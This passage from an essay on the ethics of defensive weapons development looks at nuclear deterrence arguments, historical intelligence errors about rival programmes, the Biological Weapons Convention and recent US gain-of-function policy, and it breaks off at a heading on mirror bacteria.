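One can oppose deterrence without the Wrongful Intentions Principle. Jeff McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, thinks the argument from intentions fails but that there are other strong moral arguments against the policy. Douglas Lackey offered one in 1982, which he summarises in *Immoral Risks* (1985). He argued on the utilitarian ground that the number of people who live or die matters most. He estimated that a war between two nuclear powers would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a United States that had given up its nuclear weapons. Deterrence therefore saves lives only if an attack after disarmament would be more than fifteen times as likely as a war under deterrence. Lackey did not believe it would be, so he concluded that the United States should disarm even if the Soviet Union would not.

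Suppose, with invented figures, that a one-sided attack would kill 10 million people and a two-sided war 150 million. If deterrence carries a 2% chance of war and disarmament a 20% chance of attack, the expected deaths are 3 million under deterrence and 2 million under disarmament. Lackey's conclusion follows. But suppose that disarmament also brings a 40% chance of Soviet domination, which deterrence would prevent. If domination is as bad as 2.5 million deaths, the two policies come out equal, and if it is any worse, deterrence wins. (How far a nuclear monopoly would really let its holder dominate others is uncertain, given the poor record of nuclear threats.)

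Nobody knows these probabilities, and Kavka thinks this changes how a government should choose. In his description, deterrence carries a risk of nuclear war, while disarmament carries a greater risk of a lesser disaster, domination by the rival. A government can't calculate expected deaths without reliable probabilities. It could instead choose the policy with the least bad worst outcome, which would favour disarmament, but it would then be ignoring its rough knowledge that disarmament is more likely to end in disaster. Kavka proposes, roughly, that if both outcomes are disastrous enough, a government may choose the policy less likely to end in disaster. He concludes that deterrence is permissible on utilitarian grounds, which is less than a duty.

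McMahan (1986) argues for American disarmament from a different principle. He prefers a policy that makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad one more likely, as long as the increase is not much larger than the decrease and the policy has no other bad effects that outweigh the gain. Disarmament would not meet this condition if it made war slightly less likely and domination much more likely, so he and Kavka disagree partly about the facts. They also need to compare how bad the two disasters would be. Poland and Czechoslovakia eventually regained their independence, but Kavka allows that nuclear retaliation might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race. If so, it is hard to treat domination as a comparable disaster.

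Lackey also objected that deterrence endangers countries that cannot impose any risk in return. By his count, about two thirds of the world's people lived in such countries in 1985. He added that it would be odd to call deterrence a duty, because if the United States kept its missiles and also built a perfect shield, it would stop Soviet leaders from fulfilling their own moral duty to deter.

### Building a forbidden weapon in order to ban it

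In *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies*, Pfaff would let a state develop a technology that is already prohibited, or would be because of its effects, only to the extent that doing so deters others or gives the state leverage to obtain a ban or other controls. The state must work on those controls at the same time, justify developing the weapon and fielding it as separate decisions, and treat the whole course as a last resort. Pfaff acknowledges the danger that a weapon will spread once it exists. Chemical weapons bans held in Europe during the Second World War, but the weapons killed thousands of people in the Iran-Iraq War.

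His example is Russia's exploding bullet and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. It supports the rule only if Russia obtained the ban because it had the bullets. The bullets may have helped by giving the sixteen states at the conference something definite to ban and by showing that Russia was giving something up. But an ordinary bullet already puts a soldier out of action, so the other states lost little by agreeing. Prussia asked the conference to go further and deal with any scientific discovery that had military uses, but Britain and France opposed the proposal and it failed. That suggests the ban succeeded mainly because few governments wanted the weapon.

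Pfaff concedes that Russia did not develop the bullet as a bargaining chip either. The case shows that a state that already has a weapon can lead an effort to ban it, but a state that creates one for that purpose takes a much larger risk if an accident during development could be disastrous.

Using a weapon as leverage also raises Kavka's problem again. A weapon helps its owner bargain for a ban only if other states care whether the owner might field it. If fielding it would be wrong, the state is threatening to do something it should not do. Russia largely avoided this problem because it could offer restraint without threatening anyone.

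Pfaff reasons similarly about American nuclear weapons in Europe. He thinks it would have been acceptable to possess them for deterrence if no permissible alternative was equally effective, even though only a supreme emergency could have justified using them. This supports possession if NATO intended to use the weapons to stop an invasion that was about to succeed. It gives less support to possessing them for revenge after an attack has already destroyed the country, because there is then no defeat left to avert.

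### What the law says

In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, gave an advisory opinion on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges found that both would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but they could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. They split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and the president adopted it with his casting vote.

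The judges also said that if a use of force would be illegal, so would a threat to use it. This rule resembles the Wrongful Intentions Principle, but it concerns threats, so a government could break it even by bluffing. But the judges declined to rule on the policy of deterrence. They agreed unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and bring the negotiations to a conclusion. One could argue from the case they left undecided that a state may threaten nuclear retaliation to save itself, but nothing in the opinion suggests that it has a duty to do so.

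The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 and in force since 2021, has no exception for extreme self-defence. Its members may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. By late 2025 more than seventy states had joined, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states and no member of NATO had done so. The treaty binds only its members, and nearly all of them had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons.

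## Were earlier builders right about their rivals?

The arguments so far assume the rival is a threat, but a government has to judge that from limited evidence about a country that is probably hiding what it does. In four cases, historians can now compare what governments believed with what their rivals were doing. In the first three, fear of a rival led the United States to build atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles. In the fourth, the United States gave up biological weapons, and the Soviet Union secretly kept making them.

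### The German bomb

In August 1939, Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter he had prepared with the physicist Leo Szilard. The text, printed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project*, contained only two facts about Germany. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments on uranium. This suggested that Germans were interested in uranium, but not that they were making a bomb. Einstein asked Roosevelt to appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, find them money and secure a supply of ore, but he didn't ask for a bomb. He later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build one, he "would have never lifted a finger", a remark that Time traces to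 a 1947 *Newsweek* article.

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, gave the British government a fuller argument the following spring. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) admitted that they had no information that anyone else had thought of their design. But the physics had been published, so a German could have had the same idea, and a plant for separating uranium might be too small to attract attention. They argued that no shelter would protect people on a large scale, and that the best reply to a German bomb would be a threat to use a similar one. Separating enough uranium would take at least several months, so a government that waited until it knew Germany had the bomb would start too late.

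Frisch and Peierls argued for building the bomb almost purely as a deterrent. They thought it might be unsuitable for Britain to use because it would probably kill large numbers of civilians, but they wanted production to start even if nobody intended to attack with it. They also recognised that the Germans might not have thought of the bomb, so they urged secrecy in case a rumour gave a German scientist the idea.

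A weakness of Frisch and Peierls's reasoning is that it applies to any country with good physicists. Germany was different because Britain was already at war with it. To their credit, they also listed evidence that could test their fear, such as German purchases of uranium and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented what they considered the best method of isotope separation.

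Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) conclude in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that Germany never started a bomb programme, rather than starting one that failed. They cite an estimate that Germany spent about 10 million marks on its wartime nuclear research, compared with 2 billion on the V-2 rocket. German scientists did no work on fast-neutron fission in uranium-235, the process that makes a uranium bomb explode, and none of them wrote anything comparable to the Frisch-Peierls memorandum.

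The historian Mark Walker has a higher opinion of the Germans' efforts. According to Popp and colleagues, who reject this view, he thinks one could say the scientists tried to build a bomb, in the sense that they worked as hard as their materials allowed. But both sides agree that the German state never made the industrial effort a bomb required. *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (Walker, 2024) describes a wartime review which found that Germany could not make atomic bombs in time to influence the war. The Germans continued their research anyway because the Americans seemed to be working on the same thing, and the German project was likewise a reason for the American one.

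Frisch and Peierls were wrong if they thought Germany was building a bomb, but they had good reason to think it could build one. Popp and colleagues believe Germany might have made a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a large, well-organised project by about mid-1940, though they consider success very unlikely even then. Nobody in Britain could have known in the spring of 1940 that Germany would not start such a project.

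The case for continuing the American bomb project was weaker than the case for starting it. In June 1942 Arthur Compton warned that German atomic bombs might fall in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German project and assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans. The United States was then moving from research to building factories, a step Germany decided against at about the same time.

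The Allies already had reassuring evidence about the German bomb project. German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by scientists a bomb project would almost certainly have needed. Peierls read these journals early in the war and found the results "on the whole" reassuring. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. In March 1944 Oppenheimer discussed a German paper that, if genuine, showed the Germans were far behind, but he warned that it might be a deception. Some writers believe that a British spy, Paul Rosbaud, had reported years earlier that Germany had given up on a bomb, although *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* calls that account "thinly documented".

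General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, would not treat the British conclusion as final. He wrote in January 1944 that someone first had to explain away the early interest of Germany's scientists and the reports that Germany had enough raw material. This standard made it almost impossible for evidence to end the race, since nobody can explain away every rumour about a wartime enemy. That November, Alsos, an American intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies into German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one soon, but work at Los Alamos continued.

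### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined for the reason Frisch and Peierls gave. *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005) quotes a 1985 article in which he recalled convincing himself that only an Allied bomb, and the threat to retaliate with it, could stop Germany from using one. He never imagined that the Allies would use theirs. He later thought it was folly to rely on deterrence, since Hitler, facing defeat, might well have ordered the destruction of London whatever happened to Germany.

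In March 1944 Groves said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. But according to The New York Review of Books, this was not why he finally left. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, he says he stayed because he couldn't be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut. He resigned late that year, when he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project long before.

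*Rotblat Account* gives several reasons why Rotblat's colleagues stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists were untroubled by such questions and content to let others decide how their work would be used.

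Saving American lives was a serious moral reason to use a bomb against a country that had none, but the original argument had been about deterring a country that might have one. A duty to build that rests on a rival's project ends when that project ends. Anyone who wants to continue must make a new argument and show that it meets the conditions of necessity and proportionality. Around the winter of 1944–45, the physicist Robert Wilson called a meeting at Los Alamos on "the impact of the gadget", where Oppenheimer and others debated whether and why to continue now that Germany was nearly beaten. The project went on. Popp and colleagues think that by 1944 it had become so large and expensive that stopping was out of the question.

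Security officers also made it harder for anyone else to follow Rotblat. They had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to give atomic secrets to the Soviets. Their chief conceded that it was worthless, but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The official explanation was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. Scientists who had joined because of Germany therefore never heard from him that he was leaving because that reason no longer applied.

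Rotblat wrote forty years later that he could not guarantee he wouldn't behave the same way again, because he was not an absolute pacifist.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and American officials began to consider a much larger weapon, the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to start an all-out effort to develop it. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, thought such an effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none of the eight members present recommended starting one.

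In the same report, the committee called for more work on battlefield atomic bombs and for studies of how to produce more bomb material, so it did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. But the power of a hydrogen bomb was limited only by the difficulty of delivering it, and the members thought its use would go much further than the atomic bomb towards exterminating civilians. They added that only a test could show whether a design worked. It would therefore be hard to study the weapon as a precaution without also developing it.

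Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build the Super. They gave two replies to the argument that the Russians might succeed in building one. An American project would not deter the Russians from starting their own, and if the Russians ever used the weapon, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The second reply denies that the Super was necessary, on the grounds that the country already had an adequate alternative.

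In a separate opinion, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they would have made the American promise depend on the Soviet response. They wanted the president to say that it was wrong to begin developing the bomb and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to do so. They thought it very likely that existing instruments could detect a test that broke the pledge, even without inspections. Making the promise depend on the Soviet response makes their proposal easier to defend to citizens who fear that their government will be the only one to hold back.

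A memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* (1949) records that the commissioners told the president they could not finally resolve the matter. Supporters of the Super thought the Russians were bound to get it sooner or later, and that holding back would make the United States a second-class power at best. On 31 January 1950 President Truman met three senior advisers for a few minutes. According to an official who was there, he asked, "Can the Russians do it?", and when they said yes, he replied that in that case there was no choice.

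Truman asked whether the Russians *could* build a hydrogen bomb. The answer did not show that they were building one, or that an American one would protect anyone better than the bombs the United States already had. He also did not first try the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had proposed.

The Russians were in fact working on a hydrogen bomb. A group that included the young physicist Andrei Sakharov had begun designing one in June 1948, and Soviet spies had been sending home American ideas since 1945. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device that released almost half a megaton, about twenty times the power of the Nagasaki bomb (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017, *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*). The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History dates the first Soviet hydrogen bomb in the megaton range to November 1955. The committee's majority had doubted that the Russians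 would produce one within a decade, but they did so in six years.

Sakharov, who later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and his police chief Beria from building a hydrogen bomb. He thought they would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, also thinks it unlikely that Stalin would have responded in kind. A mutual ban in 1950 therefore looks improbable. The prospects after Stalin died in March 1953 are less clear, but by then the United States had already tested a hydrogen device of about ten megatons.

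The physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, defended the committee's advice in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). He thought the chance that restraint would have led to an agreement was much less than even, but that an agreement would have been valuable enough to justify a small risk. The risk was small because the United States had about 300 atomic bombs in 1950 and the Soviet Union only a handful. In November 1952 the United States also tested an ordinary fission bomb of about half a megaton, roughly as powerful as the Soviet device of the following year. If the Russians had ignored an American pledge, the United States would have had time to catch up.

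By York's argument, the United States could have been right to hold back even if Sakharov was right about Stalin. Truman was correct that the Russians could build the weapon, but that didn't oblige the United States to build it too, because the country had another way to protect itself while it found out whether they would stop.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts had little evidence about Soviet missiles, and Gresham describes the CIA's early efforts to assess them as "literal shots in the dark". In 1958 the analysts thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by 1961 or 1962. In early 1960, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, they expected 140 to 200 on launchers by the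 middle of 1961.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Perhaps 500 in 1961, or in 1962 at the latest |
| Early 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961, Air Force | About 50 operational launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961, agreed estimate | No more than 25 |
| Later historical accounts | About 4 ready to fire in 1961 |

The armed services disagreed about the figures in ways that matched their interests. In early 1960 the Air Force, which operated most of America's long-range missiles and bombers, thought the Soviet total would be near the top of the range. Another *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the State Department, described three possible Soviet programmes. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, favoured the lowest. The officers may have been sincere, because people can honestly reach the conclusion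 that suits them when evidence is thin.

According to CIA (1975), analysts improved their method from late 1959 by giving more weight to the number of launchers than to the number of missiles, because a missile cannot be fired without a launcher. Launchers for the early Soviet ICBMs were also large and easy to photograph.

The CIA's *HISTORY OF THE 'MISSILE GAP'* (1968) attributes the missile gap scare only partly to intelligence estimates. Soviet rockets had impressed analysts, politicians and the public, and people compared the missiles the Soviet Union might have with those the United States planned to have. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, partly because of secret U-2 spy flights, but he wouldn't reveal the flights to prove his point. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 election.

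The Soviet Union encouraged the mistake. In September 1961, analysts quoted in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) noted that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated" an image of great missile strength. Nikita Khrushchev had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He hoped to frighten the Americans into concessions, but his boasts also gave them a reason to build more missiles. A rival's claims and denials are therefore both poor evidence of whether it has a weapon.

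According to *Missile gap*, Kennedy's defence secretary Robert McNamara and his deputy Roswell Gilpatric, who had strongly believed in the gap, examined satellite photographs in January 1961 and saw none of the launchers. McNamara said in February that there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort. That autumn Gilpatric announced publicly that the United States was ahead. The State Department later estimated that the Soviet Union had 105 to 120 launchers in operation in October 1963, less than half the 250 that the Air Force had predicted for the middle of that year.

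But the United States kept building, and by 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and dozens of larger ones. McNamara said that year that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans. He did not think the 1961 decision was unjustified, given what he knew at the time. That is a fair defence of what he ordered in the first weeks, before the photographs had resolved much of the uncertainty, but it is harder to accept for the missiles ordered after September 1961, when his analysts had found a small Soviet force and could watch it grow from space.

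The buildup also created a real missile gap, with the United States ahead. Many historians think Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had so few that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. If so, the American response to a mostly imaginary threat put Americans in greater danger.

### Biological weapons

Biological weapons provide the strongest evidence that a rival can exploit restraint. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced them, ordered the destruction of the American stockpile and limited the programme to defensive research. His government had reviewed the weapons and found them slow and unpredictable in battle. It also feared that American work on them would help poorer countries acquire a cheap means of mass killing. American intelligence knew little about Soviet stocks, so the decision did not depend on a belief that the Soviet Union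 had none. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying "we'll nuke 'em" if anyone used germs against the United States.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then led negotiations for the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, though they may keep small amounts of dangerous agents for peaceful and protective purposes. The convention has no inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

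Soviet leaders used the Biological Weapons Convention as cover. Around the time they signed it, they began to expand their biological weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The West learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

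Soviet scientists justified their work on biological weapons by saying that the Americans were secretly doing the same. Ken Alibek, a senior manager at Biopreparat, wrote after he moved to the United States that he had believed this until he toured the abandoned American sites in December 1991. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that the United States helped create this belief by feeding Moscow false reports through double agents. A real renunciation does little to reassure a rival that cannot check it, and these reports apparently made the American one harder to believe.

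The Soviet Union gained a capability that the United States had given up. Whether this left Americans less protected depends on what their own stockpile could have done. It could not have cured plague or stopped a cloud of anthrax. Its only use would have been to threaten retaliation, which the United States could already do with nuclear weapons. A secret attack that looked like a natural outbreak might have gone unpunished, but germ weapons would have been no more useful than nuclear ones in that case, because nobody would have known whom to attack.

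The best argument for having kept the biological stockpile is that a nuclear threat was not credible against a small biological attack, and a threat to retaliate in kind would have been more believable. But a government that hesitated to launch a nuclear strike over a few hundred deaths might also have hesitated to release anthrax, which the wind could carry into neutral countries. Nixon's military advisers had few plausible plans for using the weapons.

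Keeping American biological weapons would also have had drawbacks. American laboratories could have had an accidental release like the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, and other countries would have had an excuse to start programmes. There is little reason to think the Soviet programme would have been smaller. The treaty also had some value after Pasechnik defected, because Britain and the United States could accuse Moscow of violating it. They used that accusation to press for visits to Soviet laboratories, which began in 1991.

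The United States did become more vulnerable in one way, because trusting a treaty that nobody could check made it easier to neglect vaccines, detectors and intelligence on Soviet laboratories. Those were failures to build countermeasures, and how much countermeasures require work on the dangerous agents themselves is a separate question. The Soviet deception therefore supports a duty to watch rivals and prepare defences much better than it supports a duty to match their weapons. It would have supported a duty to match them if the United States had lacked any other deterrent, or if the secret weapon could have disarmed its victims before they could respond.

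### How strong must the evidence be?

Frisch and Peierls were right that a government cannot wait for proof that its rival has a finished weapon. But it can ask for evidence that the rival has an actual programme and not just clever scientists. Such evidence includes unusual purchases, new factories, or leading researchers who stop publishing.

The earlier worked example weighing coercion against disaster shows how much this matters. Building reduced the chance of coercion from 30% to 5%, which prevented an expected loss of 25 units to the citizens, but it also added an expected harm of 10 units. Suppose the rival poses this threat only if it has a programme, and let *p* be the chance that it has one. Building then prevents an expected loss of *p* × 25 but still adds the harm of 10, so it passes only if *p* is above 40%.

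If a government initially thinks its rival is as likely as not to have a programme, building is justified. Its spies then make a search that would have an 80% chance of finding a real programme, and they find nothing. Out of 100 such cases, 50 rivals would have a programme, and the search would miss 10 of them. The other 50 would have no programme. The chance that the rival has one is now 10 in 60, or about 17%, so building is no longer justified, even though nobody has proved that the rival has no programme. Groves would have kept building until the chance was close to zero.

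(These figures count only harm to the government's own citizens. If it counts harm to everyone, building fails as before, however certain the programme is.)

The search is strong evidence only if a real programme would be hard to hide. Frisch and Peierls assumed in 1940 that a plant could be small, but the Americans learned by building one that the work took enormous factories. By the end of the war, the uranium plants at Oak Ridge were using close to 1% of all the electricity generated in the United States. As the Americans learned the scale of the task, the failure to find anything similar in Germany became more significant. Still, a large programme can escape notice if nobody is looking, and German intelligence apparently knew nothing of these plants. Biopreparat was easier to hide because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons.

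Contempt for a rival can mislead a government as well as fear. In 1945, according to The New York Review of Books, many Western politicians and soldiers thought the Soviet Union was too backward to make an atomic bomb for many years, but it took only four. A government that discounted every alarming report would have been wrong about the Soviet bomb and about Soviet germ weapons. It should therefore also be suspicious of a reassuring conclusion that rests mainly on contempt for the other side.

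The standard of evidence should also rise with each stage of building. Einstein's two facts were enough to justify paying some physicists to find out whether a chain reaction was possible, but not to justify employing hundreds of thousands of workers to build a bomb. Each stage can make the next easier to approve, because officials come to treat the money already spent as a reason to continue. A government that begins with cheap research can guard against this by deciding at the outset what it would need to learn about its rival before paying for a factory.

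### Who should check?

From late 1943 Groves directed both the bomb project and the main American effort to gather intelligence on the German one. He had strong reasons to want to finish the bomb, and he also decided when the German danger had passed. The Air Force had a similar conflict of interest when it estimated the number of Soviet missiles. People who gain from building should supply evidence about a rival, since they often know the technology best, but somebody else should judge that evidence.

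Outsiders can't judge claims about a rival without access to secret information. The committee on the hydrogen bomb heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and an intelligence official, and its members understood the physics. Truman didn't have to take their advice, but he could at least read an argument against building the bomb from people who knew how to build one. American voters in 1960 had no such help when they chose between candidates who were arguing about Soviet missiles that hardly existed.

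The people doing the work also need to know whether their reason for doing it has gone. British intelligence had largely dismissed the German project a year before Rotblat heard that the Germans had abandoned it. He acted on the news within weeks. But someone who joins a secret project because of a rival usually depends on its managers to tell him when the rival has stopped. A government that recruits people because of such a threat owes them an honest account of it, as far as it can give one without helping the enemy.

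A duty to build a weapon defensively lasts only as long as the threat does, so it includes checking whether the threat still exists. In 1940, Frisch and Peierls had already suggested what to look for in Germany. Governments could have agreed at the start to stop, or to reconsider what the bomb was for, if several years of searching found no large uranium purchases and no separation plant.

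## Does protection require having the dangerous capability?

When President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, he kept the research needed to defend against them. A memorandum from Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, allowed work on the offensive side of biological agents where it was "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required". This could allow very little offensive work or a great deal, depending on the defense. A laboratory can test a gas mask without a deadly germ, but it can't be sure that a vaccine works against a particular strain without having the strain. A duty to protect citizens therefore requires making the dangerous thing only to the extent that protection depends on having it.

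### What the Biological Weapons Convention allows

The first part of Article I of the convention bans biological agents and toxins unless their type and quantity are justified for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so the ban on agents is not absolute, as ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* explains. A state might lawfully keep a gram of anthrax to test vaccines, but it would struggle to justify a tonne. The second part bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes, with no exception for protective work.

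The exception permits defensive work but doesn't require it. It also depends partly on the work's purpose, which outsiders find hard to judge. Enemark, in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* (2006), adds that Article I doesn't mention research, which leaves the status of much work between vaccines and weapons unclear.

American officials have differed on what biodefence research is allowed. In 1975 the national security adviser Brent Scowcroft approved studies of vulnerability, but his memorandum did not expressly permit the creation of new pathogens. In 1989 the commander of the army's main biodefence institute told the Senate that the Biological Weapons Convention prohibited research to make microbes more virulent, more stable or easier to spread. By 2004 the government was planning work in the same areas, which it described as threat assessment.

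### Three secret projects

On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects.

- **Clear Vision** built and tested a Soviet-designed bomblet for spreading bacteria, using harmless substitutes. A contractor did the work for the CIA.
- **Bacchus** assembled a small production plant from equipment anyone could buy, to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. It also used harmless bacteria.
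- **Jefferson** was a plan to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described in 1997, to see whether the American vaccine would stop it.

Victoria Clarke, the Pentagon's spokeswoman, defended Jefferson at a briefing that afternoon (International Information Programs, *Transcript*, 2001). She said the government had "absolutely an obligation and responsibility" to protect its soldiers from biological weapons and planned to proceed once the legal reviews were complete. That obligation supports making the strain only if the government had no other adequate way to find out whether its vaccine worked.

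Jefferson comes closest to meeting that condition. The strain already existed, and the Americans had been asking the Russians about a sample since 1997. In August 2001 the Russian laboratory applied for a licence to export one. A sample would still have brought the hazard to the United States, but nobody would have had to make the strain again. Tucker reports in *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004) that Moscow was still refusing to share the strain three years later. Enemark thinks the fairer reading of the convention would allow Jefferson, because the project responded to a known threat and would have produced only a tiny quantity of the strain.

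Clear Vision is harder to defend. Enemark points out that the convention bans delivery equipment based on what it is designed for, whatever its owner intends. A rifle used to stir paint was still designed to fire bullets. American law exempts delivery systems with a protective purpose, which may be why officials thought the project was legal. But the United States had argued, when it objected to another member's reservation, that the ban covers items whose design shows they could have no other use, and that seems to include a bomblet made to scatter germs.

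The question behind Bacchus was reasonable, and answering it did not require a dangerous organism. The agency behind the project was also looking for signs of production that inspectors or spies could use. But the project still showed how to equip a plant, and Enemark considers its legality questionable at best.

The United States had left all three projects out of the annual declarations that members of the convention exchange to build confidence. Clarke said that intelligence work tends to remain secret and that hostile countries should learn as little as possible about it. Secrecy is a sensible way to hide a gap in a vaccine, but it also hides the evidence that the work was defensive. Tucker thinks that if Iran had run the same projects in secret, the American government would almost certainly have accused it of breaking the convention. In 2005 the State Department did cite Chinese studies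 of how bacteria survive in aerosols when it accused China of keeping an offensive capability.

### Copying a threat and guessing at one

Colonel Gerald Parker, who managed threat assessment at the Department of Homeland Security, said in 2004 that his programme would not make microbes more dangerous just to ask "what if", but might do so if it had validated information that somebody else already had. As with building a weapon, the reason would then be somebody else's actual programme rather than the possibility of one.

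An example with invented figures shows why the distinction matters. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone will attack with an engineered germ in the next ten years, and that having studied that exact germ beforehand would save 50,000 lives. If spies know which germ the enemy has, making it for study saves 1,000 lives on average. If making it also adds a 0.5% chance of a leak that would kill 50,000 people, it causes 250 deaths on average, so the project does more good than harm.

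If the spies don't know which of twenty equally likely germs the enemy will use, making one of them saves 50 lives on average but still loses 250. Making all twenty saves 1,000 lives but loses 5,000, and nineteen of those germs are new hazards that no enemy had thought of using.

Tucker doubted that governments can guess well what an enemy would do. Analysts tend to assume that an enemy would approach a technical problem as they would, an error he called mirror-imaging. He thought the government greatly overrated what terrorists could do, since the public evidence about al-Qaeda showed only crude efforts with familiar agents. Foreign governments could also mistake American efforts to anticipate threats for an offensive programme and start their own.

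Tucker worried most about theft by insiders, because a vial is easy to carry out of a laboratory. By mid-2004, more than 11,000 people in the United States had permission to work with the most dangerous agents. In 2001, someone had posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists, killing five people in the worst biological attack in recent American history. Tucker wrote before anyone had identified the sender, but the FBI later concluded that he was an insider, Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's own biodefence institute. Ivins killed himself before he could stand trial, and a scientific panel found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

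Tucker wanted to protect people through research on drugs that work against many germs, and on factories that can produce a new treatment within weeks of an outbreak. Neither requires anyone to invent a new germ. He would still have let the president authorise tests of ordinary drugs or vaccines against an engineered germ that another country had already made. A duty to build countermeasures could therefore include making a small amount of a known agent on rare occasions, but it would hardly ever include making a new one.

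### Research the United States will no longer fund

"Gain-of-function" research gives an organism new abilities, and the controversial kind makes a germ more harmful or easier to catch. Its supporters say it can show which natural viruses are close to causing a pandemic. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), an order that described the dangerous kind as a threat to American lives. The order directed officials to end federal funding for it and to replace the existing rules within 120 days.

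The replacement took more than a year. In the policy of 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) declared that the benefits of some research cannot outweigh its risks, and that nobody should do it "in any circumstance". According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the ban covers work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving certain results, such as making an agent spread more easily or making vaccines against it less effective, if these could seriously harm society. Borderline projects can still get funding after an independent body reviews them. The policy also covers federal agencies that conduct research themselves, so the agency behind a new Project Jefferson would at least have to explain why the project was not prohibited.

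The policy cites readiness against biological threats as a reason for life sciences research, but its ban applies regardless of what rivals do. If the government had thought that the risk of rivals building a technology was reason enough to build it too, it would have kept that option open.

Some scientists think the government has given up too much protection. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) argue that the limits could leave the country less ready for outbreaks. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that 40 projects halted in 2025 remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, thinks the policy's wording is so unclear that it could prove too lax as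 well as too strict.

These objections are strongest where the research carries little risk of a pandemic. If a tuberculosis project tests a treatment and does not make the bacterium more dangerous, stopping it removes protection without preventing any hazard. The objections are weaker for experiments that would create a contagious virus not seen in nature, because a universal flu vaccine could protect against the natural viruses too.

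The ban is also limited to federal funding. Jones Day (2026) notes that, according to the policy, Congress would have to act before the government could stop such research by every American organisation. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026.

### Mirror bacteria

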